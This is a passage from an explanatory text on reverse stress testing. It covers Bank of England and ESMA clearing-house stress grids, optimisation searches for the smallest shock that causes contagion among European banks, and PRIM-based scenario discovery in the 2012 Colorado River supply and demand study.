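| ICE Clear Europe futures and options | Energy, share and interest-rate contracts | Default fund runs out with two defaults at 1.5× shocks, or with three at 1× if concentration costs are added |
| LME Base | Base metals | Survives two defaults at 1.5× without concentration costs |
| LCH SwapClear | Mainly interest-rate swaps | Default fund runs out at 1.5× with more than two defaults and concentration costs |
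| LCH ForexClear | Currency contracts | Needs further calls on members in some combinations |
| LCH RepoClear | Loans secured on UK government bonds | Survives two defaults at 2× |
| LCH EquityClear | Shares | Never needs the other members' contributions |

Only at ICE Clear Europe and LME Base did some combinations exhaust even the further calls on surviving members.

The Bank described the 1.5× scenario as well beyond the worst moves on record. It implies falls of 24% in the FTSE 100 and 25.5% in the price of oil within two days. How extreme these falls look depends on how far back the record goes. In the scenario, the S&P 500 falls by 19.5% in two days, but in October 1987 the index fell by about 20% in one day.

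A year earlier, the Bank of England's *2024 CCP supervisory stress test results report* had located the breaking points more exactly by interpolating between the multiples. With two defaults and no concentration costs, both LME Base and ICE Clear Europe ran out of resources at about 1.2 times the basic shocks, at which point the moves in key products exceeded 130% of the historical worst. The 2024 and 2025 multiples are not comparable, because the basic scenarios differ. The 2024 scenario already included some shocks beyond the historical worst, and the Bank attributed the better results in 2025 to a milder scenario. The same two services still ranked worst in 2025, when they used the largest shares of their default funds, even though commodity prices rose in the 2024 scenario and fell in the 2025 one.

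The Bank did not treat either exercise as a pass-or-fail test or a check on compliance. It also acknowledged that the 2025 version was "not strictly a reverse stress test", because it did not identify precise breaking points. Each cell of such a grid is a forward stress test, and the supervisor finds the edge of the failure set by seeing where losses begin.

### How firm the numbers are

Clearing houses all face the same shocks, whereas each bank in the ECB's exercise wrote its own scenario. Clearing houses also know their members' positions in each contract. The order in which parties bear losses is fixed by contract, so no one has to guess who would bear the next euro. Each cell in the grid is therefore an estimate in euros, conditional on the assumed shocks and defaults.

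Some of the inputs are less certain. ESMA has no direct access to the clearing houses' own pricing models, so it relies on data that the clearing houses submit and national authorities check. Concentration costs are even harder to estimate. The Bank assumes that a clearing house can sell only a quarter of a product's average daily trading volume each day, and adds a cost for the risk of holding the rest. In 2025, adding these costs raised the share of the default fund used at LME Base from 12% to 53%, and at ICE Clear Europe from 19% to 39%. The Bank acknowledged that its measure may make some metal and energy contracts look harder to sell than they are.

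The grid also covers only the positions held on one day, 26 March 2025, which the Bank chose to precede that April's market turmoil over tariffs. Walker (2026) reports in *Euronext, Ice Europe default funds reach new peaks* that default funds at ICE Clear Europe and Euronext Clearing had reached new peaks by the second quarter of 2026, while the clearing houses' own capital had not kept pace. A larger fund can absorb more losses, but funds generally grow because the risks they cover have grown, so a fund's size alone doesn't show whether the breaking point has moved.

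Neither authority estimates how likely it is that two large members default during a price shock, so the grid cannot be used to forecast losses. The result is semi-quantitative, although its loss estimates are unusually reliable.

### Shocks in one direction

Multiplying a scenario by 1.5 or 2 makes it larger without changing its direction. In the earlier example with a loss of 4a + 3b and a threshold of 15, suppose the supervisor's scenario is (2, −1). The loss is 5, and doubling the shocks raises it to 10, so a supervisor who stopped there would report no failure. The scenario reaches the threshold only when the shocks are tripled, at a distance of 6.7 from normal conditions, but the nearest failure, (2.4, 1.8), is at a distance of 3.

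The 2017 shortfalls depended heavily on the direction of the shocks. With five defaults and doubled shocks, the scenario in the grid left a shortfall of €14.3 billion, while the other two left €0.1 billion and €3.6 billion. The direction also determines which members pose a risk. Nine non-bank members of LME Clear, which runs LME Base, had losses larger than their own resources when metal prices rose in the Bank's 2024 scenario, but none of its 18 non-bank members did when prices fell in the 2025 scenario.

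The same weakness appeared in real markets in 2022. The European Systemic Risk Board, an EU body that monitors threats to the whole financial system, had built the scenario for ESMA's fourth test around an economic downturn linked to COVID-19. After the invasion of Ukraine, some energy prices moved further than the scenario had assumed, and some commodity prices moved in the opposite direction.

Both authorities have since widened the search. The Bank reverses every shock in its scenario except those to volatility. In 2024 the reversed scenario exhausted the prefunded resources of ICE Clear Europe. In 2025 it produced larger losses than the original scenario at every service except EquityClear, but no default fund ran out. ESMA picks the few prices to which each clearing house is most exposed, tries every combination of up, down and unchanged, and looks for past days that resemble the most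 harmful combinations. In 2024 none of these historical scenarios emptied a default fund. When ESMA made them 50% more severe, six of them did. Three clearing houses were affected, but no single scenario emptied the default funds of more than one.

The Bank's newest method draws 50,000 scenarios from a statistical distribution fitted to past market moves. It keeps about 1,000 that are severe and sufficiently different from one another, chosen partly by Mahalanobis distance, and runs them through a simplified model with two defaults. Fewer than ten exhausted the prefunded resources of any clearing house. These counts don't give a probability of failure, because the Bank discarded near-duplicates before running the model and assumed the two defaults every time. The method searches much more broadly than the grid, but it still samples directions, whereas the network studies in the next section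 use optimisation to search all of them.

### Members that do not react

In the grid, the supervisor sets the defaults and the price shocks separately. In a real crisis, a price shock can cause the defaults, and the sale of a defaulter's positions can move prices again. Concentration costs capture part of the second effect, but the model does not pass the new prices on to the other members.

The surviving members also have to find money. The Bank estimated that its 2025 scenario would trigger about £90 billion of payments to clearing houses to cover the day's losses, with non-bank firms owing £17 billion to £40 billion of that. It thought the large banks could easily pay, but some non-banks might have to sell or borrow against assets. After defaults, members must refill the default funds, and in Britain a clearing house can make up to three further calls on them within six months. ESMA's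 fourth test found six firms that each belonged to at least ten clearing houses, so the same firm may face calls from several.

ESMA wrote in its 2017 report that such second-round effects matter more as scenarios become more extreme, and that its analysis therefore "cannot predict the impact" of such events. The €14.3 billion in the bottom right-hand corner is thus the least reliable figure in the table, and probably too low. The €0.7 billion for two defaults at 1.2 times the shocks is more reliable, because that scenario is closer to the conditions the model was built to represent.

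In its sixth stress test, ESMA will estimate for the first time how the measures that clearing houses take when their resources run out would affect members and others who depend on them. Regulation Tomorrow's *ESMA announces sixth stress test exercise for CCPs* (2026) expects the test in the first quarter of 2027.

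## Finding the smallest shock that brings down a network of banks

An optimiser, a program that searches for the best solution to a problem, can look for failures across all combinations of shocks instead of only the few a supervisor has chosen. It can also include the contagion that the clearing-house tests left out. In *Reverse stress testing interbank networks*, Grigat and Caccioli (2017) used this approach to study 44 large European banks. They looked for the smallest losses from outside the banking system that would spread from bank to bank until every bank had lost a given share of its equity, the amount by which its assets exceed its debts.

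### How distress spreads

When a bank loses equity, it becomes less likely to repay its debts, so the banks that lent to it mark down their loans. That reduces their own equity, and their lenders mark down loans too. Grigat and Caccioli modelled this with the linear form of DebtRank, a common rule for contagion between banks. In its simplest version, if a borrower loses 10% of its equity, its lenders mark down their loans to it by 10%.

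The damage to a lender depends on how large the loan is compared with its equity. Each entry Λᵢⱼ of the leverage matrix Λ is the amount bank i has lent to bank j, divided by bank i's equity. If bank i has €10 billion of equity and has lent €5 billion to bank j, then Λᵢⱼ is 0.5, and a 10% loss at bank j costs bank i 5% of its equity. A parameter β scales all the markdowns and is also the share of a loan that the lender loses if the borrower defaults, so it should lie between 0 and 1.

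Let uᵢ(t) be the share of its equity that bank i has lost by round t from outside causes, such as bad mortgages, and hᵢ(t) the share it has lost in total. Then

hᵢ(t) = uᵢ(t) + β Σⱼ Λᵢⱼ hⱼ(t − 1).

The largest eigenvalue of βΛ, written λ here, is the average factor by which losses grow each time they pass through the network. If λ is below 1, each round adds smaller losses than the one before. *Systemic risk measured by the resiliency of the system to initial shocks* (Klinčić, Zlatić and colleagues, 2023) shows that with β = 1 the losses then settle at h = (I − Λ)⁻¹u, where I is the identity matrix. If λ is 1 or more, even a small initial loss eventually consumes the whole system.

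The optimiser has to find outside losses that leave every bank with a total loss of at least ℓ after T rounds. Many sequences of shocks do this, so Grigat and Caccioli chose the one with the smallest total squared shock, which is the sum of the squared changes in uᵢ across all banks and rounds.

### A network of two banks

Suppose two banks have €10 billion of equity each. Bank 1 has lent €5 billion to bank 2, and bank 2 has lent €2 billion to bank 1. With β = 1, bank 1 loses 0.5 for each unit that bank 2 loses, and bank 2 loses 0.2 for each unit that bank 1 loses. For simplicity, the outside shock strikes only once, and failure means a combined loss of 0.6 of one bank's equity, or €6 billion.

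A loss that travels from one bank to the other and back shrinks to 0.5 × 0.2 = 0.1 of its original size in two rounds, so λ = √0.1, or about 0.32. The final losses are

h₁ = (u₁ + 0.5u₂)/0.9 and h₂ = (0.2u₁ + u₂)/0.9,

and their sum is 1.33u₁ + 1.67u₂. Each euro that bank 2 loses from outside causes costs the two banks €1.67 in total, while a euro lost at bank 1 costs them €1.33.

As in the earlier example with two shocks, the smallest shock is the point closest to the origin on a straight line. It is about (0.18, 0.22), compared with (0.30, 0.30) if there were no loans between the banks. Contagion reduces the outside losses needed from €6 billion to about €4 billion. Bank 2 has the larger direct loss because more of its losses pass to the other bank, but bank 1 has the larger total loss, 0.32 against 0.28.

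The next table scales both loans up and down. The size of a shock is its distance from the origin, and the last column gives bank 2's share of the total squared shock.

| Loans between the banks | λ | Smallest shock (bank 1, bank 2) | Size | Bank 2's share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | (0.30, 0.30) | 0.42 | 50% |
| As above | 0.32 | (0.18, 0.22) | 0.28 | 61% |
| Doubled | 0.63 | (0.085, 0.121) | 0.15 | 67% |
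| Tripled | 0.95 | (0.011, 0.017) | 0.02 | 71% |

As λ approaches 1, the smallest shock shrinks towards nothing, and more of it falls on one bank.

### Results for 44 European banks

Grigat and Caccioli found both patterns in their data, which cover each bank's equity, total lending to other banks and total borrowing from them in 2015. On average, the banks had lent other banks 0.8 times their equity, but one had lent 6.2 times its equity, according to the paper's supplementary information. With β = 1, the largest eigenvalue, λ, was 1.38. They varied β to test other values of λ.

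In a simplified system where all banks are identical, the smallest shock can be calculated with a formula. With 20 rounds and a target loss of 10% of equity, each bank must lose 5.2% of its equity from outside causes when λ is 0.5, 0.73% when λ is 1, and 0.0025% when λ is 1.5. For comparison, the Royal Bank of Scotland's write-downs in 2008 came to about 26% of its equity, and those of UBS to about 42%.

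In the real data, the shock also became concentrated in fewer banks as λ rose towards 1, and stayed concentrated at higher values. At λ = 1.5, the shocks to the five hardest-hit banks alone produced about 70% of the final losses, while shocks to five banks picked at random had no such effect. The concentration comes from differences in leverage, since identical banks would share the shock equally at any λ.

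Taken literally, an eigenvalue of 1.38 means that ordinary daily losses should have destroyed Europe's large banks in 2015. The model implies this because it assumes that lenders recover nothing from a defaulting borrower (β = 1), banks never cut their lending, and governments never step in. Grigat and Caccioli acknowledged that these assumptions are strong and treated the results as a bound, since real contagion is weaker and the real smallest shock is therefore larger. But a lower bound close to zero hardly helps a supervisor judge how much the banks can withstand. The value of β at which the system becomes unstable is more informative. With these loans, λ falls below 1 once β is below about 0.72, so the system is stable if lenders can expect to recover more than about 28% of a defaulted loan.

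### Ranking banks and allocating capital

The optimal shock is larger for some banks than for others, so it can also be used to rank them. Grigat and Caccioli used each bank's share of the total squared shock to measure its importance to the system. Ten of the 15 European banks that regulators classed as globally important in 2015 were among the top 15 in this ranking.

They then tested whether supervisors could use it. They added 5% to the system's total equity, either by raising every bank's equity by 5% or by giving each bank an amount proportional to its share of the shock. The targeted distribution reduced losses much more when λ was above 1, but the uniform 5% increase worked slightly better when λ was below 1. In both cases, each further increase in capital helped less than the one before.

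This test favours the targeted distribution, because Grigat and Caccioli measured the losses in the same scenario that produced the ranking. Once the most exposed banks have more capital, the smallest shock may hit other banks. A stricter test would be to rerun the search after each distribution and compare the sizes of the new smallest shocks.

The ranking of the banks also depends on how the analyst defines failure. The two-bank example shows this if we add a third bank of the same size that neither lends to the others nor borrows from them. If failure means a combined loss of 0.9, the smallest shock is about (0.22, 0.27, 0.16), and the isolated bank ranks last. If every bank must lose at least 0.3, as in Grigat and Caccioli's version of the problem, the smallest shock is (0.15, 0.24, 0.30), and the isolated bank ranks first because no losses reach it from the others and its whole loss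 must come from the initial shock.

When contagion is weak, a high rank may therefore mean only that a bank is well protected from the others' losses. This may partly explain why the targeted distribution did no better at low λ. When contagion is strong, losses reach every bank that has lent anything, and the optimiser can concentrate on the banks that spread them most.

### Loans that nobody has observed

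Grigat and Caccioli knew how much each bank had lent and borrowed in total, but not who had lent to whom. They estimated the individual loans with the RAS algorithm, which adjusts a table of loans until every row and column adds up to the known totals. Without further information, the algorithm produces a network in which every bank lends to every other.

Suppose banks A and B have each lent €10 billion, and banks C and D have each borrowed €10 billion. A model that spreads the loans evenly would have each lender lend €5 billion to each borrower. In reality, A may have lent everything to C, and B everything to D. Trouble at C would then cost A twice as much as the model predicts, and B nothing.

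Several checks give some support to the results. When Grigat and Caccioli randomly changed each bank's equity by up to 10%, its rank moved by less than one place on average and by six at most. The banks' shocks were also highly correlated across 2014, 2015 and 2016. In their supplementary information, Grigat and Caccioli found the same main patterns when they generated 100 networks with only 60% of the possible loans. But they did not report whether the same banks still ranked highest in those networks, and real interbank networks are often much sparser. The equity check kept the assumption that every bank lends to every other bank.

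Another way to deal with the missing data is to search over its possible values. *Robust Risk Quantification via Shock Propagation in Financial Networks*, by Ahn, Chen and Kim, uses an optimiser to vary the unknown parts of the network and look for the highest default probabilities consistent with the available information. If a bank looks safe even then, the unknown loans are not a reason to doubt its safety. The method is pessimistic, because the worst network that fits the totals may be very different from the real one.

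### One optimum, several possible answers

Finding the smallest shock requires judgement, because the result depends on how the analyst measures shocks and how losses spread. The table changes one assumption at a time in the original two-bank example, with failure still defined as a combined loss of 0.6.

| Assumption changed | Resulting shock (bank 1, bank 2) |
|---|---|
| None | (0.18, 0.22) |
| Add up the shocks without squaring them | (0, 0.36) |
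| Losses spread only after a default | (0.30, 0.30) |
| Outside losses at bank 1 are twice as volatile | (0.32, 0.10) |

Squaring makes one large shock count for more than two shocks half its size, so minimising the sum of squares spreads the losses across banks. If we instead minimise the total number of euros lost, the entire shock falls on bank 2, where each euro does the most harm. The choice of measure therefore determines whether we are testing for broad trouble or for a disaster at a single bank.

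The third row replaces DebtRank with a rule that Larry Eisenberg and Thomas Noe proposed in 2001. Under their rule, a bank pays its debts in full if it can, and otherwise divides what it has among its creditors. Lenders therefore lose nothing until a borrower has used up all its equity. In this example neither bank comes close to that point, so contagion disappears and the smallest shock is the same as for two unconnected banks. The shock in the first row is smaller because DebtRank passes on losses long before a bank defaults.

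Neither rule is always right. The 2008 crisis showed that lenders mark down loans to weakened banks, but they seldom do so in exact proportion to the lost equity. An analyst can therefore repeat the search under several rules to see which results, such as a bank's high ranking, do not depend on the choice of rule. *Rethinking Financial Contagion* (2016) makes this easier by placing five contagion models, including Eisenberg and Noe's, in a single framework for stress tests.

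### Payment networks and yes-or-no decisions

Under DebtRank, final losses are a weighted sum of the shocks, so the failure set has a flat edge and a standard optimiser can find its nearest point. The search is harder under Eisenberg and Noe's rule for payment networks, because the equations change whenever another bank defaults. If bankruptcy itself is costly, for example because of legal fees and hurried asset sales, losses also jump at each default.

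Researchers represent defaults by giving each bank a variable that is 1 if it defaults and 0 if it does not. The result is a mixed-integer program, an optimisation problem in which some quantities can take any value and others only whole numbers. Fifty banks have more than a thousand trillion possible combinations of defaults, but good solvers can rule out most of them without checking each one. One such program searches for the most likely scenario that pushes a measure of systemic risk above a threshold, and it can include bankruptcy costs. It has been tested on data from the European Banking Authority.

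Ararat and Meimanjanov (2019), in *Computation of systemic risk measures*, used mixed-integer programs to compute how much each bank pays in networks of this kind, and then how much capital the banks need. They found that the yes-or-no variables can make the set of acceptable capital requirements non-convex, so a supervisor cannot assume that the average of two safe ways of distributing capital is also safe.

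A very large shock may leave a bank unable to pay even its creditors outside the network, and the usual linear equations for payments between banks then have no solution. *Worst-Case Contagion in Financial Networks* (2026) extends the calculation to this case by letting banks switch between paying something and paying nothing. It works in the forward direction, computing guaranteed lower and upper bounds on the largest loss that a shock of limited size can cause. A reverse stress test can use the same bounds. If the upper bound for all shocks of a given size is below the failure threshold, no shock of that size can cause failure in the model. Most searches cannot guarantee this, because failing to find a smaller shock does not prove that none exists.

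### The most plausible failure

The last row of the table takes into account how likely each shock is. Grigat and Caccioli's measure treats a loss of 1% of equity as equally likely at every bank and unrelated to losses elsewhere. Suppose instead that bank 1 holds riskier assets, so that its outside losses are typically twice as large as bank 2's. The most plausible failure is then (0.32, 0.10), with most of the initial losses at bank 1, because bank 1 is more likely to lose a given euro even though a euro lost at bank 2 still does more harm.

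The Mahalanobis distance from the first example makes this adjustment. If the shocks follow a normal distribution, minimizing the squared Mahalanobis distance instead of the squared shock finds the most plausible shock that causes failure, rather than the smallest.

This partly brings back the probabilities that reverse stress testing was meant to avoid, because the analyst must estimate volatilities and correlations. But searching for the smallest shock without these estimates already assumes that all volatilities are equal and all correlations are zero. If the analyst openly states a different assumption, others can at least dispute it.

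Overall volatility, like the fatter tails in the first example, changes the probability of failure but not the most plausible scenario. Suppose the outside losses in the original two-bank example are independent and normally distributed with a mean of zero. If their standard deviation is 10% of equity at both banks, the probability of failure is about 0.25%. If it is 20%, the probability is about 8%. The most plausible failure is (0.18, 0.22) in both cases, because it depends only on the ratio between the two banks' volatilities. An analyst can therefore find it without knowing how volatile the coming year will be overall.

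The historical data used to measure a scenario's plausibility may contain more than one pattern. Zhou and Nolde (2024), in *Reverse stress testing via multivariate modeling with vine copulas*, examined a bank's portfolio of five currencies, using daily data from August 2008 to June 2020. For most of the period, large losses came with a rise in the exchange-rate series for the Canadian and Australian dollars. On another group of days, mostly between December 2015 and February 2016 and after March 2020, they came with a fall. A search for the single most likely cause of a large loss would have found only one of these patterns, so Zhou and Nolde separated the two groups and searched for a scenario in each.

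### From many candidates to a short list

A related problem arises when the failure set has an irregular shape. An optimiser usually improves a scenario in small steps and stops when no small step helps, so it may find one failure and miss a more plausible one far away. In their framework for corporate loans, Hurlin and colleagues start the optimiser from many different points and keep every distinct solution.

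Their scenarios combine economic shocks with an index of geopolitical risk. They suggest an index based on how often newspapers report wars, threats and terrorism. Each scenario changes the probability that borrowers in a given industry default and the share of a loan that the bank loses if they do. For example, a shock that adds 1 to the logarithm of the odds of default raises a 2% default probability to 5.3%. The model turns these changes into a severe loss on the whole portfolio and recalculates the bank's capital ratio.

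So that the candidates cover different levels of tension, they also fix the geopolitical index at several values and find the most plausible economic shock that would cause a breach at each, which shows how bad the economy would have to be. They then generate many variations around all these solutions and keep those that breach the limit and are nearly as plausible as the best one. The analyst chooses the tolerance. For instance, a tolerance of 2 on the squared distance admits scenarios at least 37% as likely as the most plausible failure.

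A bank's board cannot discuss thousands of scenarios, so the last step reduces the pool to a short list, typically 5 to 12. The list starts with the most plausible failure, and each later scenario is the candidate farthest from all those already chosen. This prevents the list from filling up with near-copies. It also tends to select scenarios at the edge of the pool, which are often the least plausible ones admitted, so the tolerance strongly affects what the board sees. For each scenario, Hurlin and colleagues report the capital ratio, the plausibility score and the shocks that contribute most.

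Starting from many points makes the search less likely to miss an important failure, but does not rule it out. The framework has not yet been applied to real data, and its threshold needs correcting. The threshold is meant to represent the ECB's fall of 300 basis points, but the formula reduces the capital ratio by 3% of its own value. A bank with a ratio of 15% would count as failing at 14.55% instead of 12%, so the method as written would find much milder scenarios than the ECB asked for.

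### Forced sales and recurring victims

Banks can also harm each other by selling the same assets at the same time, which the ECB's 2026 exercise did not model. *Reverse stress testing: Scenario design for macroprudential stress tests* (Baes and Schaanning, 2023) bases its search on this effect, using data from the EBA's 2016 stress test.

In the model, a shock first reduces the value of assets that banks cannot easily sell, such as ordinary loans. Some banks then have too little capital for their size and must sell bonds to shrink. The sales push down bond prices, which causes losses at every bank that holds the same bonds and may force further sales. Each bank chooses what to sell to minimize its own losses. The algorithm searches for the initial shocks that cause the most contagion when banks respond this way.

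Baes and Schaanning generated 10,000 worst-case scenarios and clustered them into twelve families, each concentrated in a particular region. Scenarios within a family could differ widely but tended to damage the same banks. They concluded that the exact choice of scenario matters less than whether it puts enough stress on the most vulnerable banks. If they are right, a supervisor can identify which banks to watch without knowing what the next crisis will be. Some of this overlap in damaged banks is to be expected, however, because the algorithm targets the weaknesses that cause the most contagion in every scenario.

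Klaus Düllmann of the ECB, speaking in a personal capacity, raised several doubts about an earlier draft at an EBA workshop. According to his slides (2019), the draft examined 22,500 scenarios and kept the 400 in which forced sales cost more than €40 billion. He questioned that threshold because a different one might select different scenarios and change the results. He also objected that the draft paid much more attention to severity than to plausibility. Its scenarios followed the historical correlations between prices and stayed below a maximum size, but within those limits the draft did not distinguish likely scenarios from very unlikely ones. He added that averages across scenarios could hide a few extreme cases that drove the result.

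His question about the rule that forces banks to sell may matter most. The draft used a leverage limit, which compares a bank's capital with its total assets. The banks in the model mostly sold government bonds. Under a limit based on risk-weighted assets, selling these bonds often does little for a European bank's ratio, because they usually carry a risk weight of zero. The bank would have to sell riskier assets, such as corporate bonds, and the losses would fall on other holders of those assets. Running the search under both limits would show whether the same banks still suffer.

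## Scenario discovery in Colorado River planning

People deciding whether to build a desalination plant need to know how dry the climate would have to become before the existing supply fails, and which other uncertainties matter. Scenario discovery can provide this information, whereas an optimiser returns only one failing scenario or a short list of them. A Colorado River study completed in 2012 applied scenario discovery to more than 23,000 simulated futures.

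The Colorado River supplies seven US states and Mexico. A compact between the states divides its basin at Lee Ferry in northern Arizona. Colorado, New Mexico, Utah and Wyoming make up most of the Upper Basin, and Arizona, California and Nevada make up most of the Lower Basin. Two large reservoirs store water from wet years for use in dry ones. Lake Powell is just upstream of Lee Ferry, and Lake Mead is farther downstream, behind the Hoover Dam. Water managers measure water in millions of acre-feet (maf), and one maf is about 1.2 cubic kilometres. Users hold rights to more water than the river can reliably supply. They have mostly avoided shortages because the reservoirs hold several years' flow and the Upper Basin states do not yet use their full shares.

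In January 2010 the Bureau of Reclamation, the federal agency that manages the dams, began a joint study with the seven states. The Bureau's *Colorado River Basin Water Supply and Demand Study* (2012) examined how reliably the river could meet the region's needs through 2060 and what it would take to close the gap between supply and demand. The partners wanted a shared technical basis for later decisions, which the states would have to negotiate, and did not have to choose a project during the study. Analysts from RAND joined the Bureau's staff and two engineering firms on the study team, according to RAND's *New Colorado River Basin Study Examines Tremendous Challenges* (2012). Groves, Fischbach and colleagues later described RAND's part, which was to identify the conditions for failure and compare ways of preventing it.

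### Robust decision making, step by step

Conventional analysis stalls if the parties cannot agree on what the future will be like. Robust decision making starts from a proposed plan instead. In *Scenarios Emergent!*, Lempert (2017) describes the method's aim as getting people to agree on a decision even if they still expect different futures.

The participants begin by listing their goals, the actions they could take and the uncertainties that might matter, and by deciding what counts as failure. On the Colorado, working groups from federal agencies, states, Native American tribes and conservation organisations did this for water deliveries, electricity, water quality, flood control, recreation and wildlife. Some thresholds followed from physical facts. For example, a Lake Mead level below 1,000 feet above sea level in any month counted as a failure, because the lower of the intakes then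 supplying Las Vegas could not pump below that level. The thresholds for boating and wildlife took more judgement. The analysts ran a simulation with past river flows and fixed demand, and counted a future as failing if conditions became worse than in that run.

Next, the analysts simulate the plan in many futures. The Bureau of Reclamation used its own planning model, which follows 12 reservoirs and more than 400 water users month by month and applies the operating rules as a set of "if-then" statements. The analysts prepared 1,959 sequences of future river flow from four sources:

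| Source of the flows | Sequences |
|---|---|
| Measurements from about the past 100 years | 103 |
| Reconstructions reaching back nearly 1,250 years | 1,244 |
| Wet and dry spells from the reconstructions, with flow volumes closer to the measured ones | 500 |
| Climate models | 112 |

They combined each of the 1,959 sequences with six demand projections and two assumptions about how the government would operate the reservoirs after the existing rules expire in 2026. This produced 23,508 runs.

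The third step is scenario discovery, the search for the few conditions that best separate the failing runs from the others. The participants then compare possible responses, including their costs and side effects. Finally, they revise the plan or add new futures and repeat the cycle, because a plan that fixes one weakness may have another. They stop when they find a plan whose remaining failures they can accept.

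### How PRIM finds a box

The usual search method in scenario discovery is the Patient Rule Induction Method (PRIM), which Jerome Friedman and Nicholas Fisher published in 1999. It describes failures with a box, a set of upper or lower limits on some of the inputs, such as "rainfall at least 10% below normal and demand at least 5% above".

Suppose an analyst has run a model 1,000 times with different values of rainfall, demand and several other inputs, and the plan failed in 100 of the runs. PRIM starts with a box that contains all 1,000 runs. It then tests removing a thin slice, say 5% of the runs, from each side of the box, such as the 50 wettest runs, the 50 driest or the 50 with the highest demand. It removes the slice that leaves the highest share of failures among the remaining runs. If none of the 50 wettest runs failed, removing them raises the share of failures from 10% to 10.5%.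 The box now holds 950 runs, and the algorithm repeats the test on these.

The method is "patient" because each cut removes only 5% of the runs left in the box. It takes about 41 cuts to get down to about 120 runs, so no single cut does much damage. An algorithm that halved the box at every step would get there in three cuts, but one bad cut could lose many of the failures. After peeling, PRIM tries pasting slices back on in case an earlier cut went too far.

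The result is a series of shrinking boxes. In this example they might look as follows.

| Runs in the box | Failures in the box | Coverage | Density |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 100 | 100% | 10% |
| 500 | 96 | 96% | 19.2% |
| 250 | 88 | 88% | 35.2% |
| 120 | 75 | 75% | 62.5% |
| 60 | 48 | 48% | 80% |
| 30 | 27 | 27% | 90% |

As the box shrinks, its density (the share of its runs that fail) rises but its coverage (the share of all failures it contains) falls, so the analyst has to choose where to stop. Only 25 of the 880 runs outside the box of 120 fail, or about 3%. The box of 250 runs might suit someone who wants a warning of most possible failures, while someone who has to justify an expensive project might prefer the box of 60, because the plan nearly always fails there.

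A box should also be simple enough for people to remember and discuss. Two limits are manageable, but a box with seven is little more useful than a list of runs. A fourth limit that raises the density only from 62.5% to 65% is probably not worth adding. No formula determines how much density to give up for simplicity, so the software Lempert describes produces several boxes, and the people who will use them choose one. The analyst can also set aside the runs in the chosen box and search the rest for a second box, which may reveal a different way for the plan to fail.

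### When deliveries failed

The table shows the form of the study's results for water deliveries, assuming no new projects. The flows are natural flows, the amounts that would pass Lee Ferry if nobody upstream stored or used any water.

| Failure | Threshold | Futures that fail by 2060 | Conditions that best describe the failures |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deficit at Lee Ferry | Less than 75 maf reaches the Lower Basin in ten years | 19% | Average flow below 13.8 maf a year, and driest eight years below 11.2 maf a year |
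| Low Lake Mead | Below 1,000 feet in any month | 47% | Average flow below about 15 maf a year, and driest eight years below about 13 maf a year |
| Upper Basin shortage | More than 25% of requested water missing in any year | 86% | At least one year below 8.3 maf |
| Lower Basin shortage | More than 1 maf missing over two years | 86% | Low flows, with limits that depend on the operating rules after 2026 |
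| Unmet extra demand in the Lower Basin | More than 1 maf a year beyond the states' basic shares, tightening to 0.25 maf by 2060 | 100% | None |

For the Lee Ferry deficit, the box had a coverage of 85% and a density of 87%. It held a little under a fifth of all futures, and only about 3% or 4% of the futures outside it failed. Both limits were necessary because many futures had a severe eight-year drought but enough water in the other years, and most of these did not fail. A box defined by drought alone would have had a much lower density. Demand and operating rules, which the parties might have disputed at length, hardly affected whether this deficit occurred.

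For Lake Mead, the operating rules mattered too. Under the rules adopted in 2007, cuts in deliveries stop growing once the lake falls to 1,025 feet, at which point the states have agreed only to consult each other. The analysts' alternative was to cut deliveries as far as necessary to keep the lake above 1,000 feet. This protected the lake in all but the climate-model futures, but it caused larger shortages for the Lower Basin because it added no water.

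In the last row of the table, every future crossed the failure threshold, so the search could not separate failures from successes. Planners can still conclude that the Lower Basin cannot rely on the river for its extra demand, but the result does not help them decide which conditions to watch. A threshold that no future crosses would be equally unhelpful for that decision.

The Bureau of Reclamation could use these percentages to compare periods, although, like the counts in the Inland Empire study, they are not probabilities. Lake Mead fell below 1,000 feet in 13% of futures in the years to 2026 and in 40% between 2041 and 2060.

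### A different comparison of the options

The study team received about 160 proposals from a public call for ideas, ranging from fixing leaks and reusing wastewater to piping in water from the Missouri River. It combined similar proposals, rated them on 17 criteria and assembled four portfolios. For Portfolio B, the team favoured proven and reliable technologies, including several desalination plants. For Portfolio C, it favoured options that need little energy and leave more water in the river. Portfolio C also included a water bank, in which Upper Basin users would save water and store it to meet their obligations at Lee Ferry in dry years. Portfolio A contained every option in B or C, while Portfolio D contained only the options in both.

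The simulations added an option only when a signpost indicated that a failure might be a few years away. The signpost for Lake Mead combined a water level of 1,040 feet with a five-year average flow of 13.35 million acre-feet, and gave about three years' notice.

| Portfolio | Maximum yield (maf a year) | Futures with a Lee Ferry deficit, 2041–2060 | Years with Lake Mead below 1,000 feet, 2041–2060 |
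|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 16% | 19% |
| A | 6.3 | 4–5% | 3% |
| B | 5.6 | 9–11% | 3% |
| C | 4.7 | 4–5% | 5% |
| D | 4.0 | 9–11% | 6% |

When the analysts averaged over all futures, the four portfolios reduced failures by similar amounts. The differences became clear only inside the boxes that scenario discovery had found. In the driest box, C prevented more Lee Ferry deficits than B or D and cost less than A or B, mostly because of its water bank. In the same futures, B protected Lake Mead better than C or D and cost less than A. The choice between portfolios therefore depends on a value judgment about which basin's failures matter more.

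The boxes also provided a measure of progress. With Portfolio A in place, a Lee Ferry deficit typically required a long-term average flow below 13.2 maf instead of 13.8, and an eight-year drought below 10 maf instead of 11.2. Water managers can use this semi-quantitative result directly because it expresses the portfolio's benefit as the additional drought the system can withstand.

The analysts also tracked when each simulation added each option, which let them separate urgent investments from ones that could wait. Towns and cities needed to conserve water by 2060 in nearly every future. Importing water from the Missouri was necessary in only about 30% of futures under the portfolios examined, and the first stage of desalination on the California coast in about 15%. Building all of Portfolio A regardless of need would have cost almost $8 billion a year. With signposts, the median annual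 cost in 2060 was $2.5 billion to $3.5 billion in futures resembling the measured record, depending on the portfolio, and $3.6 billion to $5.8 billion in the climate-model futures.

These results are optimistic, partly because the simulations assumed that planning and permitting for every option would begin in 2013, which the Bureau of Reclamation itself called unrealistic. The water bank that Portfolio C relied on for its success also faced large legal and political obstacles. The portfolios made dangerous releases below Hoover Dam slightly more common, because fuller reservoirs have less room for flood water.

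In a later RAND analysis, which Lempert summarises, Evan Bloom reintroduced probabilities at the end. He grouped the futures by the size of the response they would require, from business as usual to a transformation of how the region uses water. He then mapped the best strategy for each combination of probabilities that someone might assign to these groups. Two people with different expectations can use such a map to see whether their disagreement affects the decision.

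### Known faults and their remedies

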